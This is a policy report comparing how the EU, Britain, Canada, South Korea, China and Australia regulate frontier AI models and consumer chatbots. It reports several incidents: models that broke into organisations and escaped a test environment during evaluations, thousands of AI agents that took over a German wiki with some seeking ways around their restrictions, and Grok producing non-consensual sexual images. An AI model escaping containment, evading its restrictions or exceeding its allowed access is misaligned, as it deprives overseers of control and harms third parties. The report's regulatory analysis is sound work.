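No frontier regulator has operated long enough to show how serious the problem is. Researchers could study agencies that oversee a handful of large companies, such as airliner manufacturers. They could count how many officials left to work for those companies and how often agency managers overruled their own experts, then compare the results with those of similarly sized agencies that regulate thousands of firms.

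### Safeguards that do not depend on who is in charge

Congress can still make either kind of agency harder to control. One option the Congressional Research Service lists is Senate confirmation, which gives senators a say in who runs the agency. Congress could also require a quorum, a minimum number of commissioners who must be present before the agency acts. If seats are divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would require at least one member of the minority party to agree to each decision.

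These voting rules slow an agency down, which matters more when it has to stop a dangerous release than when it is writing advertising rules. They also work badly against a president who wants no regulation, because since *Slaughter* that president could fire enough commissioners to leave the agency without a quorum.

Rules about the work itself would probably protect evaluators better. Congress could write the centre's duties into law, fund it for several years at a time and require it to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a deadline. The administration would then have had to publish a finding on Fable or openly break the law. Congress could also require that any order withdrawing a model include the test results behind it, and let the developer challenge the order before a federal judge, whom the president cannot fire. These rules would work equally well for a frontier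 division inside a combined regulator.

Full redundancy would need evaluators whom the president does not appoint. Congress or a group of states could pay a university laboratory to repeat a sample of the federal tests, using methods that are safe to share. If the two sets of results began to differ after a change of president or director, Congress would have good reason to suspect interference.

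## The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had legal power over frontier models, and the United States still has no regulator with such power. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. It also enforces many of the rules that protect people who use the biggest companies' chatbots, so for those companies it is close to a combined regulator. Britain divides the work between separate agencies. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no power to regulate them, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, and several other agencies deal with harm to consumers.

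### Who enforces the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models, such as GPT-4o, and for systems, the products built on them, such as ChatGPT. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced ones must address large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two could cover some consumer harms, such as a chatbot manipulating lonely people on a large enough scale.

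The rules for systems are closer to ordinary consumer protection. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, deepfakes must carry a label, and the Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Which authority enforces these rules depends mainly on who made the product.

Under the original Act, the AI Office supervised a system if the same provider had also developed the underlying model. The EU changed this rule in amendments published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the AI Office exclusive power even when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also gives the Office exclusive power over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly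 users in the EU and already have special duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Legislators left several fields to national specialists, including medical devices, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts.

| Product | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A frontier model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company or group that developed its model | AI Office |
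| An AI feature inside a very large platform such as X | AI Office |
| A companion app that a small firm builds on someone else's model | National authority |
| A medical device or a bank's credit-scoring system | National authority |
| A system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities therefore cover the smaller companies that a regulator of only the largest developers would miss. But if a small firm's companion app harms a teenager because of a fault in the model, the national authority can investigate the app, and only the AI Office can investigate the model.

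A national authority that suspects that ChatGPT violates the AI Act cannot bring its own case under the Act. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. This prevents conflicting orders, but if the AI Office declines, nobody else can enforce the Act against ChatGPT. National officials can still use other laws, such as those on privacy.

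### The Grok investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

The Commission opened a formal investigation in late January 2026. It used the DSA because its enforcement powers under the AI Act were still six months away. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and to send the Commission a special report before they introduce a feature that could greatly change those risks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it would examine whether X had done this for Grok. The legal question is therefore mostly what X did before it switched the feature on. A frontier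 evaluator would ask xAI much the same question about a model that could help with cyberattacks.

Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites Washington Post reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, it would matter to both a consumer investigator and a frontier evaluator.

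The investigation was still open on December 3, more than ten months after it began. According to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, the Commission can impose interim measures while it investigates. Ireland's media regulator is helping because X has its EU base there. An earlier DSA case against X began in December 2023 and led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising and obstacles to researchers.

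There is no evidence that work on frontier AI caused the delay. The Commission's DSA officials are separate from the AI Office's model evaluators, and the previous case was already slow before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. Vergnolle points to heavy pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement. A large platform is also likely to contest a case at every stage.

### Grok under the amended rules

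If the scandal happened now, the AI Office would have power over Grok's underlying model, the chatbot inside X and the separate Grok app, because X and xAI belong to the same group. The Commission's DSA officials would still investigate X as a platform. A national authority would handle any app that another company built on Grok's model, and Ireland's data protection authority would deal with X's use of people's photographs.

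The amendments try to set an order for these investigations. For AI inside a very large platform, the starting point is the risk assessment that the platform writes under the DSA. The AI Office can open its own case afterwards. This works badly if the platform leaves its chatbot out of the assessment, as X did three times with Grok. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to rule that platforms cannot choose which of their integrated services to assess.

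The law also limits what the two groups of officials can share. According to the Council's text, officials can use information obtained under the AI Act in a DSA case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the DSA officials found an internal warning that Grok's filters do not work, the AI Office would have to demand the document again or ask X for permission before using it to enforce the AI Act. Shared records are one of the better arguments for a single regulator, but the EU restricts sharing even between two investigating offices inside one institution. It does so to be fair to the company, which is entitled to know what a document is for when it hands it over.

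The restriction matters less inside the AI Office. The AI Act covers both models and systems, so the office should be able to use records from a chatbot case when it examines the underlying model. This is an advantage of having one office supervise both the model and the chatbot of a company like OpenAI.

The July amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2. Companies whose products are meant for other purposes need reasonable safeguards against such use. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will share enforcement, and that victims can complain to them or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta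 what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

The day after the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge a ban. But many of these sites probably belong to small companies that use other people's models, so most of the enforcement will fall to national authorities. The best-known case, however, concerns one of the largest companies. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or just vigorous enforcement of its existing ones.

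### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

The Hugging Face break-in was the first test of the frontier rules, which include a duty to report serious incidents. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had both reported their incidents to the Commission before they became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office therefore learned of the incidents without waiting for a complaint, which is the purpose of incident reporting.

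The companies then voluntarily gave the AI Office more documents. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found these documents insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

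By mid-October the AI Office had found no breach and imposed no penalty. It was not publicly known whether its letters to the two companies were simple requests or binding decisions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to the July incident. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think this exemption covers the incident. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act may apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. This is a serious gap for a frontier regulator because July's escape happened during a test. The EU could close it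 by requiring reports whenever a model gets out of a test environment, whether or not the model is on the market.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much discretion the reporting duty leaves companies. Between May 11 and July 2, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for software developers, and left messages for one another. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some agents looked for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI filed a report, but a Commission spokesman would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", since the law requires a report without undue delay.

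OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. A spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Without a published threshold, OpenAI can decide for itself whether to report doubtful cases, and the AI Office will have trouble showing that the company decided wrongly.

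The AI Office can evaluate models directly as well as read about them. Detailed rules on access to models and the use of outside experts took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But the Office still has to build much of the capacity to use these rules. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announces a plan to expand the EU's testing capacity, especially for cyberattacks. The expanded capacity should be ready by 2027. Until then, the EU will have stronger powers over frontier models than Britain but probably weaker testing.

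The AI Office may also use its formal powers sparingly. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the office will continue to rely mainly on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers when these fail. Developers also generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A model as old as GPT-4o, released in 2024, would qualify for that delay.

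### Pressures on the AI Office

After four months of enforcement, there is no evidence that consumer cases are crowding out frontier work at the AI Office. If anything, the early signs suggest the opposite. The office's first information requests largely concerned security and safety, though Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that they also covered copyright. On October 9, its panel of outside experts held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control (European Commission). But the Hugging Face incident had happened only three months earlier, and the experience of Britain's Financial Services Authority suggests that neglect comes after several quiet years.

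Several of the July amendments could push the office toward consumer cases later:

- It has a deadline for answering national authorities, whose requests will mostly concern products that people already use. The amendments set no similar deadline for evaluating a new frontier model.
- It can recover the cost of a successful case about a chatbot or other system from the company, though the text does not promise that the money will return to the office's own budget.
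- The EU must give it "adequate resources", but no rule reserves any of them for frontier models.

The fines also give officials who want publicity a reason to favor nudification cases over frontier-model cases. A company that breaks the nudification ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the rules on frontier models is €15 million or 3%.

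The complaint tool that the AI Office opened in August puts milder pressure on the office. Anyone can use it to report a product the office supervises, but the office may choose which complaints to pursue, whereas Europe's privacy authorities must handle them all. The December ban could bring a surge of complaints, which would be a chance to check from the office's staff hours whether complaints crowd out its other work.

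The office also promotes AI, which supporters of a frontier body might dislike. It can run a "sandbox" that gives small companies priority and helps them get AI products to market, and its scientific adviser works on innovation and adoption as well as testing. Judging by Carrigan's study of American agencies, this role may be a bigger risk to the office's performance than covering both chatbots and frontier models.

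Nobody seems to have documented two EU authorities asking OpenAI for the same records about Hugging Face. The Grok case has had more investigators (the Commission, privacy officials and French prosecutors), but they have acted under laws with different purposes. The amendments require authorities to take account of one another's fines for the same conduct, so a company should not be fined in full twice.

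### Spain's agency and the alternatives

Each EU country decides how many authorities will enforce its share of the AI Act. In 2023, before the Act was final, Spain created the EU's first dedicated AI agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in A Coruña.

Even Spain does not give one agency responsibility for all AI supervision. The government's draft law of March 2025 would make AESIA the main authority but leave biometric and border systems to the data protection agency, systems used in courts to the judiciary's governing council, and those used in elections to the electoral board. Financial regulators would supervise AI in their own field. The draft therefore relies on AESIA for general expertise and on specialist bodies in areas where AESIA would have to learn a great deal from scratch.

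FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Enforcement Fragmentation* describes an Irish bill under which a central AI office would coordinate 15 specialist authorities, each responsible for its own field, such as education, employment or finance. FoxxeLabs predicts confusion when those authorities have to work to different dates. Poland has been moving toward a new national oversight body, which would be closer to Spain's approach.

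Nobody can yet say which approach works better. Most of the detailed work for national authorities will come from the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The July amendments postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, differences between countries will mostly reflect how quickly each one appointed its authorities.

Spain's agency, AESIA, is also a limited precedent for a combined regulator because it has no power over frontier models, which the Commission supervises for the whole EU. Spain and Ireland differ only in how they organise the remaining work, which mostly concerns products and the people they affect. A future comparison of the two could help Congress decide whether to pool consumer enforcement, but it would provide little evidence on whether frontier evaluators belong in the same agency.

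### The British institute's new name

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle explained in a letter that others already handled those last two subjects.

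The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. It pointed out that the government had previously committed to tackling those harms through its own institute, and it could not tell whether there was still a plan to deal with them elsewhere.

Kyle was right that Britain has other authorities. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces privacy law and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. But neither has the institute's early access to frontier models or comparable technical staff. If a model treats people differently because of their accents, the equality commission would probably have to learn about it from a victim. The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection is therefore strongest for faults that an evaluator could find before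 release but a victim might never notice.

The institute still worked on some consumer harms after the change. The same announcement created a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including fraud and child sexual abuse. The persuasion experiments with the University of Oxford, which came after the renaming, are also useful for understanding scams. In December 2025 the institute reported that about a third of the people it had surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, which is an obvious starting point for studying dependence on chatbots.

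Making child sexual abuse images is a crime in Britain even when the purpose is to test a model's safeguards. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups run such tests. The EU's July amendments address the same problem by allowing for testers who have a defence under national law. Frontier evaluators need similar permission when they test a model for weapons knowledge, so a legislature could write one set of rules for both kinds of testing.

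There is no evidence that consumer cases have taken time from the institute's frontier evaluations. It has no duty to answer complaints, and it chooses its own research on fraud and persuasion. The trade-off is that it cannot compel companies to do anything. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers later spoke of putting the institute on a legal footing. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly still able to withhold its latest model from the institute, which a legal right of access should prevent.

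### Ofcom and the chatbot gap

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the Act covers a chatbot if people can use it to share material with other users, if it searches the web, or if it generates pornography. The Act did not clearly cover a private conversation between one person and a chatbot that did none of these things. Many of the conversations in the American lawsuits about suicide and delusion were of that kind.

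Grok exposed this gap within weeks. On January 12, 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexual images that Grok had made and users had shared there, which it could do because X is a social network. In February it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because of how the Act applied to chatbots. Ofcom's power over the same company and model therefore depended on where a user had typed the request. The privacy regulator began a separate investigation of both X and xAI because the images used people's personal data.

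Later that month the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. This would cover chatbots that produce abuse images or encourage suicide, since both kinds of content are illegal in Britain. It would do less about chatbots that agree with users' delusions, because most of what they say would be legal. To address that problem, regulators would need companies to have a legal duty to test how their chatbots treat vulnerable people. The institute already has many of the skills to design such a test.

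The AI Security Institute could in principle have warned Ofcom about Grok's safeguards before the scandal. But it had no duty to test those safeguards or to tell Ofcom what it found, and xAI had no duty to allow the tests. A shared testing centre in the United States could have the same weakness.

### The regulators' forum

Britain handles overlaps between regulators mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, privacy and communications regulators set up in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. In 2024 the forum opened a trial service that gave companies one joint answer to questions involving several regulators. This is an inexpensive way to reduce duplicated demands, at least for companies that ask before launching a product.

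The forum is less suited to finding gaps. It coordinates consumer regulators, but its four members do not include the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. To address this, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill in March 2025 that would create an AI Authority. The Authority would check whether existing regulators cover the risks and coordinate their work, but would leave most enforcement to them.

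A simpler step would be to make the institute a member of the forum and have it record each finding it passes to a regulator and what the regulator did next. No such record seems to be public. If Ofcom and the privacy regulator often acted on the institute's findings, Britain would have good evidence that separate bodies can share expertise without merging. If the institute rarely sent them anything, the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry would look much better founded.

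## Canada, South Korea, China and Australia

Canada's government wants to merge privacy and online-safety regulation, which Britain leaves to separate regulators that coordinate through a forum. Two bills from June 2026 would create a single commission for online safety, chatbots and companies' use of personal data, but it would have little power over frontier risk. South Korea is closer to having a combined regulator, because one ministry enforces both the country's rules for protecting users and its safety duties for the most advanced models. China and Australia have strong regulators of online services but leave most frontier testing to other bodies.

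| Country | Main regulator of chatbots | Who tests frontier models | Who could order changes to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (proposed) | Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | Canadian AI Safety Institute | The commission, but only over what a public chatbot tells users or does to them |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Developers and the AI Safety Institute | The ministry |
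| China | Cyberspace Administration | Developers and state-backed laboratories | The Cyberspace Administration, for services open to the public |
| Australia | eSafety Commissioner | AI Safety Institute | No agency has a specific power |

### Canada's new commission

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would set up a Digital Safety Commission. Bill C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and add a privacy mandate, as the law firm Fasken (2026) explains. The Privacy Commissioner, who now enforces privacy law against companies, would continue to oversee only the government's handling of personal data.

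Neither bill is law. C-34 passed second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, on October 29, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. By December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments pass. C-36 is further behind, and MPs had not begun to debate it by July.

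Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34, 2026) provides for a commission of three to five full-time members, although press reports usually give the number as five. Cabinet would appoint them for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause, a protection that American commissioners lost in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But cabinet would decide how many users a chatbot needs before the law applies to it, and the minister could demand information from the commission.

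A "chatbot service" has to meet five conditions. It must communicate over the internet, be publicly accessible in Canada, hold human-like conversations, and generate answers that nobody has fully scripted. It must also be able to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, because a chatbot counts if people can use it this way, even if its maker didn't intend that. Cabinet could add smaller services that pose a significant risk to individuals, which could include a niche companion app.

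Companies would need adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence or encourages a child to self-harm. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the person to a crisis service with human staff. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a doctor, encourages suicide, or manipulates people into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from reality. The rule on emotional attachment covers only part of the GPT-4o problem, because a chatbot that agreed with a man's belief that his neighbours were spying on him might not break any rule if it didn't also encourage him to become attached to it.

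Each company would send the commission a digital safety plan in which it assesses these risks, describes the staff it assigns to them and summarizes its research on them. The commission could summon witnesses, demand documents, inspect premises with a warrant and order a company to change its practices.

The top fine reported in the press, $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, comes from C-36 (Hicks Morley, *Canada tables Bill C-36*, 2026). Under C-34, the maximum is $20 million or 5% for offences such as defying an order, and $10 million or 3% for ordinary violations (all in Canadian dollars). For a company with OpenAI's revenue, the percentages matter far more than the fixed sums. Three per cent of US$25 billion is US$750 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. By comparison, California is asking for US$2,500 per violation.

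### Complaints to the commission

C-34 would let people make formal complaints only about child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and only when they appear on social media. Complainants would first have to try to get the platform to act. Unless the commission dismissed the complaint as frivolous or a duplicate, it would have to immediately order the platform to block the content while it considered the complaint.

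Anyone could also make a "submission" about a chatbot, but the commission would not have to investigate it. This discretion would protect staff from the many minor complaints that burden Europe's privacy authorities. But it would give the parent of a child harmed by a chatbot a weaker claim on the commission's time than a person whose intimate image was shared without consent would have.

Privacy complaints would go to a Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, one of the commission's members. The company or the complainant could ask the full commission to review the result. Giving this work to one member might keep privacy complaints from overwhelming the others, but C-34 lets the commission create divisions as it likes and has the chairperson allocate work among the members. Neither arrangement reserves resources for a particular kind of work. The annual report would have to cover formal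 complaints, orders and inspections, but need not mention submissions about chatbots or any technical testing. If Parliament judges the commission by that report, managers will have a reason to favour image complaints over work on chatbot design.

### The "super-regulator" debate

The government's reason for combining the tasks is that they overlap. Officials briefing reporters gave the example of children's data, which involves both privacy rights and the design of the platforms that collect it (Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*). They also wanted Canadians to have a single body to turn to when dealing with companies, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME.

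Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls the result a "digital super-regulator". He objects that five cabinet appointees would regulate speech on the largest platforms and oversee how every organisation in Canada uses personal information. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) adds that C-34 leaves roughly 50 key decisions to cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. When an MP asked what standard a platform must meet to be exempt from the bill's ban on accounts for under-16s, the minister answered that the regulator would work it out.

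Heidi Tworek, a historian and policy scholar at the University of British Columbia, told the Canadian Press that other countries keep the privacy regulator and the online-safety regulator separate. She also noted that Australia already had a safety commissioner when it banned under-16s from social media, whereas Canada would be building the agency and applying the law at the same time. Officials expect setting up the commission to take about 18 months. Until the commission has a chairperson and two other members, C-34 would let the chairperson exercise all the commission's powers alone.

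Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, understands why the government wants a "single shop", but thinks it is a mistake to take powers from the Privacy Commissioner. That office has years of experience and an international reputation, and she predicts "a period of chaos" while the new body is being set up. She also suspects a political motive, because the Privacy Commissioner answers to Parliament, while the government would have much more control over the new commission. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that the campaign group OpenMedia asked the heritage committee in November to make the commission more independent.

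Scassa's point about the transition is the strongest of these objections, because it would hold even if the merged commission eventually worked well. It applies more strongly to frontier evaluators, who are scarcer than privacy lawyers and could find other jobs during 18 months of reorganisation. Geist's complaint about unfinished rules is also fair, but Parliament could leave just as much undecided with two regulators.

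The merger would help with one conflict, over when a company should report a user to the police. In 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not alert the police at the time. C-34 would require the commission to issue guidelines on when companies should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about a threat to someone's life. MacCarthy wants a common decision maker for this kind of conflict. Under C-34 alone, the commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and explain any advice it rejected. If C-36 also passed, much of that discussion would move inside the commission.

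### Frontier risk in C-34

A few provisions of C-34 touch on frontier risk, though it was not written for that purpose. Its definition of terrorist content includes offering someone "training, skills or expertise" for an attack, so a company would need measures to stop its chatbot from teaching a terrorist to make a pathogen. The definition covers only attacks with a political, religious or ideological purpose, so it would leave out a criminal who wanted ransom money.

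The commission could also add to the list of harmful chatbot behaviours by regulation. It might try to add helping a user break into computers, or evading the operator's controls. A company could object that the commission's mandate is to promote online safety and reduce harm from online content, and a court might agree that loss of control falls outside that mandate.

The most useful provision may be the duty to summarise research. A company's digital safety plan must cover its research on any chatbot content that poses a risk of significant physical harm, even if the bill does not list that content. If a developer's tests showed that its public chatbot gave useful help with a biological weapon, the developer would probably have to tell the commission. It could leave confidential technical details out of the published version of the plan.

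None of this would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's research model was not a public chatbot. C-34 also imposes no duty to test a model before release and no general duty to report incidents, and it gives no explicit power to demand a copy of a model. Canada's commission would therefore be a consumer and privacy regulator with a small role in frontier safety, and its record will provide little evidence on whether consumer cases crowd out frontier evaluation.

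Parliament could still give it that work, and the bill would avoid some of the legal problems an American agency would face. The commission could decide cases itself without following the courts' rules of evidence, so it could use a testing laboratory's report that an American judge might exclude. It could also close a hearing to protect national security. But it would have to hire engineers under ordinary civil-service rules, and they would join an agency already involved in a dispute over speech. The Conservatives have directed much of their criticism at the bill's definition of hateful content, according to MediaPolicy.ca.

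### The earlier AI bill and the Canadian institute

An earlier Canadian government planned a dedicated AI regulator. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Amendments the government proposed in late 2023 would have added duties for general-purpose models. An AI and Data Commissioner would have helped enforce the act, so one office could have dealt with both a biased hiring tool and a powerful new model.

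The commissioner would have been an official in the department that promotes the AI industry. Critics objected to this, and to how much the bill left to later regulations. The bill died on January 6, 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session (Gowling WLG). It never reached a final vote, so its failure is not evidence that MPs rejected a combined regulator. The present government has chosen narrower laws on privacy and online harms, which leaves no bill that deals mainly with frontier models.

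The Canadian AI Safety Institute does the technical work. The government launched it in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, which is less than Britain's institute spends in a single year. It funds academic research through CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, and runs government projects with the National Research Council. It has also joined other countries' institutes in testing exercises, including one on AI agents. It has no power to make a company hand over a model or to act on what it finds.

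C-34 would let the commission make agreements with other federal bodies if the minister approves. The commission could use such an agreement to have the institute test a chatbot, much as the FTC might ask the American centre to do, but the bill would not require the institute to accept.

### South Korea's ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces most of it. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label realistic fakes. For "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans, companies must also be able to explain results, have a plan to protect users and keep a human in charge.

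Article 32 covers frontier models. A developer whose system passes a threshold for training compute must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and added further conditions. The ministry reportedly said in January that no existing model met them all, though models released since then are more likely to.

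Developers therefore do the first round of testing. The ministry can draw on Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The Act gives the Safety Institute a legal basis, which the American centre lacks. The Safety Institute studies risks and develops ways to evaluate models, but the ministry handles enforcement and can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation.

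The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, and a developer that ignores Article 32 faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death. So far, it has spent much of its effort on guidance for companies.

Other Korean agencies have acted faster on consumer harms. In February 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission got DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to suspend new downloads of its chatbot for about two months over privacy failings. South Korea has a broad AI law but has kept privacy enforcement with an independent specialist regulator, the opposite of what Canada proposes. The Act also has gaps in consumer protection, since its high-impact list does not include an ordinary chatbot that feeds a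 user's delusions.

Korea is the best place outside the EU for a direct test, because one ministry holds both tasks under one statute. Once the grace period ends, researchers could compare how many staff check labels and hiring software with how many read frontier developers' risk reports. But much of the Act is about the ministry promoting the AI industry, through research money, training data and data centres. If frontier oversight proves weak, that mission might explain it better than consumer cases would, as Carrigan's findings on American agencies suggest.

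### China's internet regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and censor. It leads the regulation of AI services that the public can use, under interim measures it issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

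The company tests its own model, or hires someone else to, and the CAC's local offices check the results. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse to answer at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer.

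This is compulsory testing before release, which the United States does not have. But the first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. A model could pass all these tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt models developed but not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory's internal research model would be exempt, as it would be in Canada.

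The CAC acts quickly against visible harms. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that undressed people in photographs or cloned voices without permission. In December 2025 it proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require a human to take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide.

Work on frontier risks is more scattered. In September 2025 a standards committee working under the CAC's guidance published a new version of its voluntary AI safety framework, which discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed institutes, represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published tests in July 2025 of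 how well leading models could carry out cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deceive people and copy themselves. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", though most were in its middle "yellow" zone for persuasion.

In China, as at the Federal Reserve and the FSA, the agency's history seems to explain what it neglected better than the idea that censorship crowded out frontier safety. The CAC regulated content long before generative AI, and nobody took evaluators away from frontier work to check political answers. A legislature that adds frontier tests to a consumer agency's existing pre-release checks should expect the agency to test first for the problems it already knows. China's political system makes comparison difficult, though, because Communist Party leaders can order any of these bodies to change course without a new law.

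### Australia's commissioner and institute

Australia created a children's online safety commissioner in 2015 and later expanded the role to cover adults. The eSafety Commissioner can enforce industry codes, order platforms to remove content and demand reports on how they protect users. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. Other agencies enforce privacy and general consumer law.

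Australia brought companion chatbots under its codes in March 2026, three months before C-34, although Taylor Owen told a news agency that he thought C-34 was the first online-harms regime to include chatbots (Malay Mail, 2026). The Australian codes require companies to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. The commissioner had already sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies in October 2025, asking how they protected children, and a company that failed to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. She could do this without a team of frontier evaluators because she was asking first about the companies' conduct rather than their models' capabilities.

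The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and placed it in the industry department. The institute was due to start work in early 2026, so it has had little time to build a record. A week after the announcement, in its National AI Plan, the government set aside the idea of a separate AI act and chose to rely on existing laws and on existing regulators, which the institute would advise.

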